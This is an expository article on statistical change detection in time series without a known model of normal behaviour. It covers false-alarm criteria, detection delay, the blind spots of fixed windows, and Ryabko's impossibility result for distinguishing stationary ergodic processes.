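# Detecting Changes in a Time Series When Normal Behaviour Has No Known Model

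## Noticing a change without a model of normal behaviour

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to decide, as readings arrive one at a time, whether the process producing them has changed. It developed in factories, where engineers could often specify how the output of a healthy machine varies. Classical tools, such as the cumulative-sum statistic that Page proposed in 1954, use that known distribution to evaluate each new reading, but for many data streams no such distribution is known.

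Household voltage is an example of a time series with no known model of normal behaviour. A meter in a house in Sceaux, 7 km from Paris, logged electricity data every minute from December 2006 to November 2010. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Individual Household Electric Power Consumption* contains the resulting 2,075,259 time stamps, about 1.25% of which have no values. The first row, which Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Load and Explore Household Electricity Usage Data* prints, shows 234.840 volts at 17:24 on 16 December 2006. According to TokHub's *Individual household electric power consumption Data Set*, each value is an average over its minute, so it covers about 3,000 cycles of the 50 Hz supply.

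Someone who monitors this stream knows the nominal voltage, a good deal of physics, and the value and time of every past reading. They do not know how probable 237 volts is one minute after 234.8, when the process will change, or what the readings will look like after it does. Grid signals obey the laws of Ohm, Kirchhoff and Maxwell, yet Tong, Wang and Zhao (2024), in *Grid Monitoring with Synchro-Waveform and AI Foundation Model Technologies*, still count the unknown probability model of voltage and current waveforms as a fundamental challenge. The grid behaves more randomly as more wind, solar and battery plants connect to it through fast power electronics.

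### Distributions, dependence and change points

The marginal distribution of a series is the distribution of a single reading, ignoring the others. The joint distribution covers several readings together, including, for instance, the chance that two in a row exceed 240 volts. The conditional distribution is the distribution of the next reading given the earlier ones. A series has temporal dependence when knowing earlier readings changes the probabilities for later ones.

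*Time Series Basics*, a Penn State course page, uses the yearly count of earthquakes above magnitude 7 over 99 years as an example. The correlation between each year's count and the previous year's is 0.54, so the previous year's count accounts for about 30% of the variation. Shuffling the years would remove almost all of this correlation without changing the histogram.

A series is stationary when its probabilities do not depend on when one starts observing it. The course page uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the mean, the variance and the correlation at each time lag stay constant. According to the page, most series met in practice fail even that. A voltage that drops every evening when the neighbours start cooking is not stationary, although nothing has gone wrong, so a detector that assumes stationarity may well raise a false alarm.

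The standard toy model of dependence is the AR(1) process (first-order autoregressive process), in which each reading is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

$$x_t = \phi\, x_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad |\phi| < 1,$$

where the $w_t$ are independent normal noise terms with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of a reading is then $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$, and the correlation between readings $h$ steps apart is $\phi^h$. With $\phi = 0.5$ the correlation ten steps apart is about 0.001. With $\phi = 0.9$ it is still 0.35.

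A change point is the moment after which readings follow a different probability law. The law can change while the histogram of readings stays the same. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) describes an AR(1) process whose coefficient jumps while the noise variance adjusts to compensate, so that every reading has a standard normal distribution before and after. Suppose the coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0. Following a reading of 2, the next reading has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44 before the change, but a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after it. A detector that examines readings one at a time cannot detect this change, which is one reason many detectors work on short windows of consecutive readings.

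### Novelty and outliers

An outlier is a value that is very improbable under normal behaviour, such as 300 volts at a household socket. Novelty means that readings follow a new probability law, though they may all lie in the ordinary range. *Novelty Detection in Time Series via Weak Innovations Representation* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction and includes a test case that illustrates it. The normal series switches between two values and repeats the previous value with probability 0.6, which rises to 0.62 after the change. Both values turn up half the time under either law, so no single reading can look odd. In 100 readings, the new law produces on average about two more repeats, while the count varies by about five from chance alone.

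A value that normal behaviour produces once in 10,000 readings will turn up about once a week in a stream with one reading a minute, so seeing one is not evidence of a change. Detecting rare values is therefore a different problem from detecting a change in the distribution.

### Two meanings of "no known model"

In most of the literature, having no model of normal behaviour means that the normal law is unknown but a reference sample of readings assumed to be normal is available. Wang and colleagues, for example, make no assumption about the form of the normal law and train on 10,000 samples in each experiment. Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020), in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, trace the formal version of the assumption to a 1996 paper by Chu and colleagues, who called it "noncontamination", and list many later papers that rely on it. The theory in this line of work lets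 the reference sample grow without limit. Real samples are finite, and *Sequential Change Point Detection in High-dimensional Vector Auto-regressive Models* (2024) reports that with limited training data a detector may run for a shorter time between false alarms than its designer specified.

Clean samples can also be hard to get. In *Early Anomaly-Onset Detection based on Wigner-Ville Distribution Slice Spectra*, Piedad, Prieto-Araujo and Gomis-Bellmunt (2026) started from 12,053 fault records of the French transmission grid, each with three voltage signals sampled 6,400 times a second. Some of the records are already abnormal when they begin. To exclude these, the team trained a neural network on 1,000 synthetic windows of normal voltage, discarded every signal whose beginning the network classed as anomalous, and kept 2,170. They also used the network to determine when each fault began.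 "Normal" in that study means that the network classed a signal as similar to synthetic normal voltage, so the error rates measure agreement with the network as much as they measure fault detection. Piedad and colleagues list a check against independent labels as future work.

Having no model of normal behaviour can also mean having no clean sample of it. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) treats the distributions before and after the change, and the time of the change, as unknown. The method ranks each new reading among the readings so far. If nothing has changed and the readings are independent, every rank is equally likely whatever their distribution, so a run of high ranks is evidence of a change. Instead of a reference sample, the method relies on an assumption about the order of the readings, which the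 Sceaux voltages would break because each is probably close to the last.

Without a reference sample, the early part of the stream has to serve as one. Yu and colleagues monitor a mean that is unknown both before and after the change. They prove that their detector works if $\Delta$, the number of normal readings before the change, multiplied by the squared ratio of the jump to the noise level, exceeds a constant times $\log(\Delta/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm. They also prove that if the product is far enough below this threshold, a version of the detector has probability at least $1-\alpha$ of never raising an alarm.

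Methods called "nonparametric" can be built for different situations. Song distinguishes models that don't describe the data with a finite set of parameters from procedures whose false-alarm rate is the same for every data distribution, and notes that neither property makes a method valid for dependent readings.

### When to stop, and how often to be wrong

An online detector is a rule for when to stop. After each reading it either waits for the next one or raises an alarm, and it may use only the readings so far. The time $T$ of the alarm is random, and $T = \infty$ if the alarm never comes. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed. Write $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ and $\mathbb{E}_\infty$ for probabilities and averages in a stream that never changes. Song lists three common ways to limit false alarms:

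- a minimum average run length (ARL), the expected number of readings before a false alarm: $\mathbb{E}_\infty T \ge \gamma$;
- a bound on the chance of a false alarm within a horizon of $H$ readings: $\mathbb{P}_\infty(T \le H) \le \alpha_H$;
- a bound on the probability of false alarm (PFA), the chance of ever raising one over an unlimited stream: $\mathbb{P}_\infty(T < \infty) \le \alpha$.

A detector that checks one reading a minute, with an independent 1/1000 chance of a false alarm each time, raises its first false alarm after 1,000 minutes on average, or about 16.7 hours. Half the time, the first false alarm comes within 693 minutes. The chance of at least one in a day is $1 - 0.999^{1440}$, about 76%. The chance of $n$ minutes without one is $0.999^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the probability of an eventual false alarm (PFA) is 1.

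| Criterion | What the 1/1000 detector achieves |
|---|---|
| ARL | 1,000 readings |
| False alarm within a horizon | 5.8% in an hour, 76% in a day |
| PFA | 1, so it fails every bound below 1 |

If the detector restarts from scratch after each false alarm, the ARL is also the average gap between false alarms, as *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) notes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, call its reciprocal the false alarm rate. On a record as long as the one from Sceaux, an ARL of 1,000 would give roughly 2,000 false alarms.

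The PFA bound is the strictest of the three. If the PFA is at most $\alpha < 1$, the risk of a false alarm within any horizon is also at most $\alpha$, and there is some chance that $T$ is infinite, which makes the ARL infinite too. Any procedure with a finite ARL therefore has a PFA of 1. A horizon bound implies that the ARL is at least $(H+1)(1-\alpha_H)$. For example, a 5% limit over a day of one-minute readings guarantees an ARL of at least about 1,369 readings, but it doesn't limit the risk of a false alarm on the second day. Yu and colleagues analyse a variant, often used in practice, that bounds the chance of a false alarm in every interval of a given length, wherever the interval starts.

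A minimum ARL guarantees much less about any particular day. A detector that raises an alarm at the first reading with probability one half, and otherwise at reading 2,000, has an ARL of just over 1,000, the same as in the example above, but half of its users get a false alarm at once. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas warn against this kind of behaviour, and their own ARL detectors also keep the chance of a false alarm within $m$ readings below $m/\gamma$. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) points out that an average is only one feature of the distribution of waiting times. This objection matters little when the wait is close to exponential, as in the 1/1000 example, because the mean then determines the rest of the distribution. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* proves that the wait approaches an exponential distribution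 for a class of detectors as their thresholds grow. *Discussion on Is average run length to false alarm* (2008), a reply to the statistician Yajun Mei, argues for replacing the ARL constraint with limits on the probability of a false alarm over local stretches of the stream.

*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) monitors the blood potassium of heart-attack patients. The exponential formula predicts a false alarm within 60 readings for 28% of stable patients at a threshold with an ARL of about 180 readings, and for 5% at a threshold with an ARL of about 1,203. Among patients who survived, 39% and 23% respectively had an alarm in that period. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium also changes, but by less. That may be right, but the same excess would appear if the assumed model of a stable patient's potassium were wrong, and a count of alarms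 cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Not knowing the normal distribution causes the most trouble when setting the threshold. If the distribution is known, a designer can simulate thousands of change-free streams and raise the threshold until it gives the desired average run length (ARL). Chu and Chen (2018) did this in *Sequential Change-point Detection for High-dimensional and non-Euclidean Data* to set an ARL of 2,000 for their comparisons. They noted that the distribution is generally unknown in practice, so they derived approximate formulas for the threshold. A designer can also set the threshold from a reference sample if it is long enough. With one independent chance of a false alarm each minute, a 5% daily risk allows one false alarm in about 28,000 readings. Estimating that rate directly takes several times 28,000 normal readings, or a couple of months of data.

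### Delay and missed changes

Detection delay is the number of readings between a change and the alarm. A missed change is one that raises no alarm within the time allowed. The delay depends on the readings just before the change, which may have left the detector close to an alarm or far from one. Shin and colleagues describe two common ways to define the worst-case delay. One takes the average delay after the least favourable history that could precede the change. The other averages the delay over all histories with no alarm before the change, then takes the change time that makes this average largest.

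Fewer false alarms mean longer delays. For independent readings, the tradeoff depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence per reading that distinguishes one probability distribution from another. As Yu and colleagues recount, Lorden showed in 1971 that the shortest possible delay under an ARL of at least $\gamma$ grows like $\log\gamma$ divided by the KL divergence. If normal readings have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean jumps by 1.2, the divergence is 0.72. The delay is then about 9.6 readings for an ARL of 1,000 and 12.8 for an ARL of 10,000, so cutting false alarms tenfold adds about three readings. These figures are leading terms for large $\gamma$, and a real delay can be longer.

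Under a PFA bound, the delay also depends on how late the change comes. The detector has to spread a fixed probability of false alarm over an endless stream, so it needs more and more evidence to raise an alarm. For example, a total of 5% can be spread by allowing a chance of $0.05/(n(n+1))$ at reading $n$, which falls to about one in 41 million by the end of the first day. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the best delay for independent readings grows like $\log T$ over the KL divergence, where $T$ here is the time of the change. For the same jump of 1.2 after a million readings, that is about 19 readings.

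The French grid study shows the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting faults quickly and reliably in measured waveforms. Its detectors raise an alarm after three successive windows score above a threshold, with each window covering one cycle of the supply. One detector, which uses the ordinary frequency spectrum, detected 433 of 436 faults with a median delay of 19.84 milliseconds, or 127 readings, but it also raised an alarm before the fault in 39.5% of the recordings. Another, which uses a spectrum that responds to interactions between frequencies, raised early alarms in only 0.69% of the recordings, but it detected only 384 faults, with a median delay of 29.84 milliseconds. These delay figures cover only detected faults, so a detector can improve its average by missing the hard cases. Measuring the share of all faults detected by a deadline avoids this problem. Within 30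 milliseconds, the first detector had detected 92% of faults and the second 64%.

Studies of learned detectors often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of these quantities. The curve plots the share of changed samples that a detector flags against the share of normal samples it flags, as the threshold varies. The area is the chance that the detector scores a changed sample above a normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Wang and colleagues' two-valued series, which has two extra repeats in 100 readings, the best detector reached 0.63.

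An AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be usable on a long stream. Suppose the scores of normal and changed samples follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.95. If the threshold is set so that one normal sample in 1,000 triggers an alarm, the detector flags about 22% of the changed samples.

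## Proofs that fixed windows miss some changes

Many detectors cut a series into short windows and treat each window of $w$ readings as one data point, the vector $v_t = (x_{t-w+1}, \dots, x_t)$. With $w = 5$ and one voltage reading a minute, the first vector covers minutes 1 to 5 and the second minutes 2 to 6. Some detectors move the window several readings at a time, or by its full length so that windows don't overlap. The detector trains on vectors from a normal period and evaluates each new vector against them.

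### Three ways to evaluate a window

Ma and Perkins (2003) use a one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that learns a boundary around most of the training vectors. In the standard version, the score of a new vector $v$ is its weighted similarity to selected training vectors $v_i$:

$$f(v) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(v_i, v).$$

A typical kernel $k$ is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ and a threshold so that at most a preset fraction of the training vectors score below the threshold. The detector then flags any new vector that scores below it. Ma and Perkins treat a novel event as an outlier among the vectors and combine the results from several vector spaces to make detection more robust.

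Negative selection learns patterns that normal windows do not contain. The idea comes from the immune system, which makes T-cells with random receptors and destroys those that bind to the body's own proteins. Dasgupta and Forrest, in *Artificial Immune Systems in Industrial Applications*, encode each reading as a string of bits and join the strings within a window. They randomly choose detectors from the strings that match no normal window, where two strings match if they agree in at least $r$ adjacent positions. The system raises an alarm when a detector matches a new window.

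They tested the method on the simulated cutting force of a milling machine whose four-toothed cutter loses a tooth after 1,500 time steps. They used the first 1,000 values as normal data and encoded each reading in 6 bits. For windows of five readings and $r = 10$, they report a detection rate of 60% with 50 detectors. At $r = 9$, the rate was 74% with only 40 detectors, because a looser rule lets each detector match more strings. Ten adjacent bits cover parts of at most three readings, so a match at $r = 10$ could not depend on how readings more than two steps apart were related, even though the window held five.

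Other detectors compare a recent batch of windows with a reference batch, often using the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This adds the average similarity between windows within each batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between windows from different batches. With a suitable kernel as the similarity measure, the population value is zero only if the windows in both batches follow the same distribution.

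Wang and colleagues object that segment-based methods tend to treat dependent windows as independent, which can cause false alarms on normal data. They also object that a window of arbitrary length can miss the dependence that matters, and this can be proved.

### A test cannot use information that its input lacks

Song states the general result as a proposition about representations, which are fixed rules $R$ that convert each observation into the form a method uses, such as a count, a projection or a flag. Suppose the observations are independent, with distribution $P$ before the change and $Q$ after it, and that $R(X)$ has the same distribution under both. Then the output of any test that uses only $R(X_1), \dots, R(X_n)$ has the same distribution with or without the change. If the test's false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$, its probability of detecting the change is also at most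 $\alpha$.

Applying the same rule to independent observations gives independent results. These results have the same distribution before and after the change, so the whole sequence has the same joint distribution as a sequence without a change. The argument holds for any sample size and any test, however sophisticated.

Song also ran a simulation in which extra measurements did not help a scan that used only eigenvalues. Each observation was a 3×3 covariance matrix estimated from either 12 or 40 measurements, and the change rotated the true matrix without altering its eigenvalues. The eigenvalue scan detected 4.6% of the changes with 12 measurements per matrix and 3.2% with 40, about the rate expected from false alarms alone at its 5% level. A scan of the full matrices detected 72% with 12 measurements and all of them with 40.

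The proposition also covers a learned score if training has finished and used separate data, because the score is then a fixed rule. It does not directly cover dependent readings, as the next example shows.

### Tosses that copy the toss four places back

Suppose a monitor receives fair coin tosses. After the change, each toss matches the one four places back with probability 0.9.

The changed tosses form four interleaved series. The first is tosses 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second is tosses 2, 6, 10 and so on. Copying happens only within a series. Four consecutive tosses include one from each series, so they are independent and all 16 patterns remain equally likely, even in windows that straddle the change. But in a window of five, the first and last tosses agree 90% of the time instead of 50%.

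If a monitor took one window of four from each of 1,000 separate streams, the windows would be independent and the proposition would apply. No test with a 5% false-alarm rate could then detect the change more than 5% of the time. Within a single stream, successive windows are dependent after the change, because each block of four tosses repeats the previous block with about one toss in ten reversed. Song notes that when entries are dependent, a change can still be detectable even if the distribution of each entry stays the same.

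The change can make a detector raise alarms more often or less often. A fair coin takes 30 tosses on average to produce four heads in a row. Under the new law the average wait is about 166 tosses, because patterns now recur in clusters with long gaps between them. A detector that raises an alarm at four heads in a row would therefore raise alarms less often after the change.

A count of heads in 400 tosses gives the opposite result. With fair tosses, the count falls outside the range from 180 to 220 about 4% of the time. After the change, the count still averages 200, but its standard deviation rises from 10 to about 29, so it falls outside the range, and the test detects the change, about 48% of the time.

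The average of any score computed from four consecutive tosses stays the same after the change. If a detector adds up such scores and waits for the total to drift upwards, the change will not cause that drift.

Comparing tosses four places apart works much better. Agreement between $x_t$ and $x_{t-4}$ has probability 0.5 before the change and 0.9 after it, and the comparisons are independent under both laws. An agreement is therefore evidence of $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$ nats for the change, and a disagreement is evidence of $\log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$ nats against it. (A nat is the unit of evidence that natural logarithms give.) The average gain after the change is

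$$0.9 \times 0.59 - 0.1 \times 1.61 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats per toss}.$$

This is the KL divergence between the two probability distributions of agreement. For an average run length (ARL) of 10,000, the leading term of the shortest delay is $\log(10{,}000)/0.37$, or about 25 tosses. A simple rule that raises an alarm after 13 agreements in a row comes close, with an ARL of about 16,400 tosses and an average delay of at most about 29.

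The same construction gives, for any window length $w$, a change that leaves the window's distribution the same. If each toss copies the one $w$ places back, any $w$ consecutive tosses are still fair and independent, but $w+1$ consecutive tosses are not. The proof doesn't show how often real processes change in this way.

D'haeseleer (1996), in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection*, calculated how much information a method loses when it turns a stream into an unordered collection of strings. If $N$ strings include $N_i$ copies of the $i$-th pattern, and every order is equally likely beforehand, the loss is

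$$\log_2 \frac{N!}{N_1!\, N_2! \cdots N_k!} \text{ bits}.$$

For example, 400 fair tosses give 100 non-overlapping strings of four. If each of the 16 patterns occurs six or seven times, discarding the order of the strings loses about 362 of the 400 bits. In the copying example, nearly all the evidence of the change is in that order. D'haeseleer's formula applies to any method that discards the order, including methods that count how often each string occurs.

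### Changes in dynamics

Similar changes can occur in continuous readings. In Song's AR(1) example, the coefficient can change from any value between −1 and 1 to any other. If it falls from 0.9 to 0, as in the earlier illustration, single readings keep the same distribution, but the change is visible in windows of two.

The choice of pair can matter too. McGonigle and Cho (2023), in *Nonparametric data segmentation in multivariate time series via joint characteristic functions*, simulated 1,000 readings whose mean rises by 0.7 after reading 300. After reading 650, the AR(1) coefficient, which is also the correlation between neighbouring readings, changes from 0.5 to −0.5 while the variance stays at 1. The correlation between readings two steps apart stays at 0.25, and pairs any even number of steps apart cannot reveal this change. Their method compares the readings on either side of each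 candidate time, using windows of 166. When it compared single readings, its statistic peaked near 300 and was flat near 650. When it compared pairs of neighbours, the statistic peaked near both changes.

Several variables can also exchange roles. Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *CHASM*, describe a process with two variables that follows $x_t = \Theta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $\Theta$ changes from

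$$\Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} \theta & 0 \\ 0 & \theta \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{to}\quad \Theta_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\theta \\ \theta & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the noise terms are independent with variance 1, both versions give each variable a variance of $1/(1-\theta^2)$ and no correlation between the variables at the same moment. If the noise is also normal, the joint distribution of the two variables at any single moment is the same before and after the change. The dynamics differ, however. With $\theta = 0.5$ and a current reading of $(2, 0)$, the expected next reading is $(1, 0)$ before the change and $(0, 1)$ after it. The expected path decays towards zero in both cases, but after the change it also rotates around zero.

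CHASM estimates $\Theta$ from the stream and monitors its largest eigenvalues. Here they change from $\theta$ and $\theta$ to $i\theta$ and $-i\theta$, which have the same magnitude but describe an oscillation.

The table below gives the average evidence available per time step in each of the four examples, for a detector that is given both laws and uses the earlier readings. The last three examples assume normal noise.

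| Change | What stays the same | Shortest window that reveals it | Evidence per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses start to copy the toss four back | Every window of up to four | 5 | 0.37 nats |
| AR(1) coefficient 0.9 to 0 | Each single reading | 2 | 3.43 nats |
| AR(1) coefficient 0.5 to −0.5 | Single readings, and pairs an even number of steps apart | 2 | 0.67 nats |
| Rotation with $\theta = 0.5$ | Both variables at any one moment | 2 | 0.67 nats |

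The drop from 0.9 to 0 provides far more evidence per reading than the copying coins do, but a detector that evaluates readings one at a time gets none of that evidence on average.

### Changes inside the normal region

A window that contains the dependence may not be enough, because many detectors reduce each window to a flag. Suppose independent standard normal readings become an AR(1) process with coefficient 0.9 and the same variance, and a one-class method has learned a circle that contains 95% of neighbouring pairs from before the change. After the change, the pairs lie close to a diagonal line, but about 92% of them are still inside the circle. The share of flagged pairs rises from 5% to about 8%, which provides about 0.007 nats of evidence per pair even if the flags are independent. The relation between neighbours provides 0.83 nats, more than a hundred times as much. Song's proposition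 explains the loss, since the flag is a representation that preserves very little of this change.

Negative selection fails completely on the coin example at any window length, because it records which strings occur but not how often, and the change alters only how often they occur. With a window of five, fair tosses eventually produce all 32 patterns, so every pattern counts as normal and no detectors remain. In *Discovering Novelty in Time Series Data*, Anstey, Peters and Dawson call it a major drawback that more diverse normal data eliminate more candidate detectors, and in the worst case all of them.

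The matching rule also makes some abnormal strings undetectable. D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman call these strings holes in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection*. For example, suppose strings have four bits, $r = 3$, and 0010 and 1011 are normal but 0011 is not. A detector can match 0011 only if it starts with 001 or ends with 011. Negative selection discards both kinds of detector, because the first also matches 0010 and the second also matches 1011. A hole is an abnormal combination of normal pieces, which is also what a change in longer-range dependence produces.

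### What longer windows cost

Lengthening the window makes more changes visible, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with window length. If a detector sorts voltage into ten levels, a window of six readings has a million possible patterns. The household record from Sceaux has two million time stamps, so it contains about two windows per pattern on average. With windows of eight readings, it contains about one for every 50 patterns. In the milling experiment, a window of five 6-bit readings has about 1.07 billion possible values, but the 1,000 normal readings contain at most 996 windows.

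Kernels and learned boundaries generalise from nearby windows, so they don't need data in every cell. They still miss more changes when most of a long window is unrelated to the change. In one of Song's simulations, each sequence had 120 independent vectors, and the correlations among the first five coordinates changed halfway through. A method based on links between nearest neighbours detected 90% of the changes when the vectors had five coordinates, 12% with 50 and 6% with 200. A window of 200 readings in which only five matter poses a similar problem, although coordinates are not consecutive readings.

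Computation also grows. The original form of negative selection generates random strings and discards those that match normal data, and the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of normal strings. D'haeseleer and colleagues introduced an algorithm whose running time grows only linearly with the number of normal strings, but its time and memory still grow exponentially with the matching length $r$. Increasing $r$ from 10 to 20 multiplies the exponential factor by 1,024.

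Longer strings also have advantages. D'haeseleer split a 3.2 MB program file into strings of up to 128 bits and found that the information loss fell steadily as the strings got longer. For a million bits of data and a 10% chance of missing an abnormal string, the theoretical minimum number of detectors falls from 12,977 with 16-bit strings to 2,077 with 40-bit strings.

A long window also takes longer to fill with changed readings. Thirty minutes after a change, half the readings in a 60-minute window are still normal. For measures such as the squared MMD, the discrepancy grows with the square of the changed share, so a batch in which half the windows have changed has only a quarter of the full discrepancy.

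Short windows evaluated separately also can't provide enough evidence for a long ARL. Any given pattern of 12 fair coin tosses appears within 8,190 tosses on average, so a detector that raises an alarm on even one such pattern cannot reach an ARL of 10,000. A longer ARL requires longer windows or combined evidence from several windows. Song reports that Wei and Xie, whose detector compares recent windows of several lengths with a fixed reference, relate the longest window to the logarithm of the target ARL. In the coin example, this logarithm gives about 19 comparisons for an ARL of 1,000 and 25 for an ARL of 10,000.

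### References that move with the stream

A detector can compare the latest readings with a fixed reference sample or with a rolling reference made up of the readings just before them. A rolling reference adapts to slow, harmless variation, such as voltage that differs between summer and winter, but it also adapts to the change the detector is meant to find. Song notes that once the reference and the current window both contain only readings from after the change, the true discrepancy between them is zero. A detector that has kept no earlier evidence may then never detect the change.

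McGonigle and Cho's formula for adjacent windows gives the time available. Suppose both windows contain $G$ readings and $m$ readings have arrived since the change. If $d$ is the discrepancy between the normal and the changed law for single readings, the discrepancy between the windows is

$$\left(\frac{m}{G}\right)^2 d \ \text{ for } m \le G, \qquad \left(\frac{2G-m}{G}\right)^2 d \ \text{ for } G < m \le 2G,$$

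and zero afterwards. With $G = 166$ and one reading a minute, the signal peaks after 2 hours and 46 minutes and disappears after about five and a half hours. In a retrospective analysis this rise and fall is useful, because the peak marks the location of the change. An online detector, by contrast, has to raise its alarm before the signal disappears.

Gradual changes are harder still to detect. Suppose the mean of independent readings with a standard deviation of 1 rises by 1.2 over 10,000 readings. The means of two adjacent windows of 166 readings then differ by about 0.02 on average, but chance gives that difference a standard deviation of about 0.11. Comparing new readings with a fixed reference would eventually reveal the full shift, but it would also raise alarms whenever normal behaviour varied with the season or the time of day.

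### Memory, lags and the limits of the objection

Fixed windows can be sufficient when a process has a short memory. In a Markov process of order $m$, the probabilities for the next reading depend only on the last $m$ readings. If the process is stationary, the distribution of $m+1$ consecutive readings determines the whole law, because it gives the distribution of the first $m$ readings and the probabilities for the next one, and applying those probabilities repeatedly generates the rest of the series. Two such processes that differ must therefore have different distributions over windows of $m+1$ readings. A window of two is enough for the AR(1) and rotation examples, and a window of five is enough for the coins.

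The relevant memory is the longer of the memories before and after the change, but the normal data show only the memory before it. Fair tosses have no memory, so the normal data would suggest a window of one. The monitor needs a window of five because of the law that holds after the change. The result also proves only that the distributions differ, and a detector may need many readings to find a small difference.

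A monitor can avoid large windows by comparing selected pairs. McGonigle and Cho's method, NP-MOJO, takes the pairs $(x_t, x_{t+\ell})$ for a chosen lag $\ell$ and compares their joint characteristic functions in two adjacent stretches of the series. This function, the average of $e^{i(ux_t + vx_{t+\ell})}$ at each $u$ and $v$, determines the joint distribution of the pair. McGonigle and Cho prove that their discrepancy is zero only if the pairs have the same distribution before and after the change. The method can therefore detect nonlinear changes in dependence that leave correlations unchanged.

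Pairs at lag 4 reveal the coin change without a model of all 32 patterns of five flips. For household voltage, a lag of 1,440 minutes compares each reading with the one at the same time the day before. A window containing both would need 1,441 readings.

McGonigle and Cho also prove that, as the series grows, NP-MOJO finds the correct number of changes visible at the chosen lag and locates them with an error that is small relative to the distance between changes. The theorem assumes continuous readings, dependence that fades quickly with time, and changes at least two windows apart. Its threshold includes an unspecified constant that depends on the unknown strength of the dependence. McGonigle and Cho say this theoretical threshold is of little practical use, and they estimate the threshold by resampling instead. NP-MOJO analyses a series after it has been recorded, so its guarantees do not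 include an ARL or a bound on detection delay.

The user has to choose the lags, and the proof for several lags assumes that each change is visible at one or more of them. McGonigle and Cho's simulations use lags 0, 1 and 2, which would not reveal that a series has started to depend on the reading four places back. Comparing readings in pairs can also miss a relation among three. Suppose independent tosses of a fair coin change so that each shows heads when the previous two differ and tails when they agree, with a 10% chance of the opposite result. Neighbouring tosses remain independent, as do tosses two apart, but windows of three tosses reveal the change. Lag 3 would also reveal it, but with about 0.22 nats of information per toss instead of 0.37.

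Each lag added to be safe requires another scan and creates another chance of a false alarm. Song notes that the threshold must account for the whole search. In Song's simulations, thresholds that gave false-alarm rates of about 5% at one fixed time gave rates between 30% and 51% when a scan searched 73 candidate times. With an unadjusted threshold, searching over lags or window lengths also raises the false-alarm rate, by an amount that depends on how strongly the scores are correlated.

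Every practical detector has finite memory, so the argument against fixed windows applies, in some form, to the methods that replace them. Khamesi and colleagues require an online detector to use memory that does not grow with the stream. CHASM can handle longer dependence by stacking the last $p$ readings, but Khamesi and colleagues use $p = 1$ in all their experiments. With that setting, CHASM's estimate of the relation between neighbouring tosses would stay close to zero before and after the coin change.

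Wang and colleagues' own detector can also miss some changes. It uses a neural network to convert the series into values that should be independent and uniform under normal behaviour. Each value depends on the last $m$ readings, and training compares blocks of $n$ values with truly independent ones. A test on a block of $n$ values therefore uses $m+n-1$ readings. If a change made each toss a copy of the one $m+n-1$ places back, the distribution of every such block would stay the same. Their convergence theorem lets $m$ grow without limit but covers only blocks of a fixed length $n$.

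## Proofs that some assumption about dependence is needed

Since a detector with a fixed memory misses some changes, an obvious remedy is to let the memory grow with the record. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes*, do this with a measure called the distributional distance, which compares two processes by the probabilities of every finite pattern of readings. For readings that take finitely many values, Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, writes it as

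$$d(P, Q) = \sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{1}{k(k+1)} \sum_{b} |P(b) - Q(b)|,$$

where $P(b)$ and $Q(b)$ are the probabilities of the pattern $b$ under the two processes, and the inner sum covers all patterns of $k$ readings.

When fair coin tosses start to copy the toss four places back, patterns of up to four tosses add nothing to this distance, and patterns of five add $0.8/30$, or about 0.027. The distance is zero only if the two processes are the same, because different processes always differ in the probability of some finite pattern.

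One estimates the distance by replacing the probabilities with the frequencies observed in two records. Ryabko and Ryabko prove that the estimate converges to the true distance as the records grow if both processes are stationary and ergodic. A process is ergodic if the share of positions at which any given pattern occurs settles to a fixed number. Suppose someone picks one of two coins with different biases at random and tosses it forever. The tosses are stationary but not ergodic, because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked.

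The definition does not limit how long the frequencies take to settle, and for some stationary ergodic processes they settle arbitrarily slowly. An estimated distance of 0.01 may therefore reflect a real difference or only estimation error, and no record is long enough to rule out the error.

### Ryabko's theorem

Suppose a procedure takes the first $n$ readings of two independent binary sequences and returns 0 for "same process" or 1 for "different processes". It is asymptotically correct for a class of processes if, for every pair in the class, its expected output converges to the correct value as $n$ grows. This requirement is weak because it does not limit the probability of error at any particular $n$.

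In *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, Ryabko (2008) proved that no procedure meets even this requirement for all stationary ergodic processes. Every procedure keeps making errors with non-negligible frequency on some of these processes, however long the sequences grow.

The theorem holds even for a smaller class, the B-processes. These are the processes that finite-memory Markov processes can approximate as closely as one likes, where two processes are close if one can generate them side by side so that their readings rarely differ. Equivalently, a B-process is the result of applying a fixed coding rule to a stream of independent readings. Ornstein and Weiss showed in 1990 that one can consistently estimate the distance between B-processes in this sense, so deciding whether two of them are identical is harder than estimating how far apart they are.

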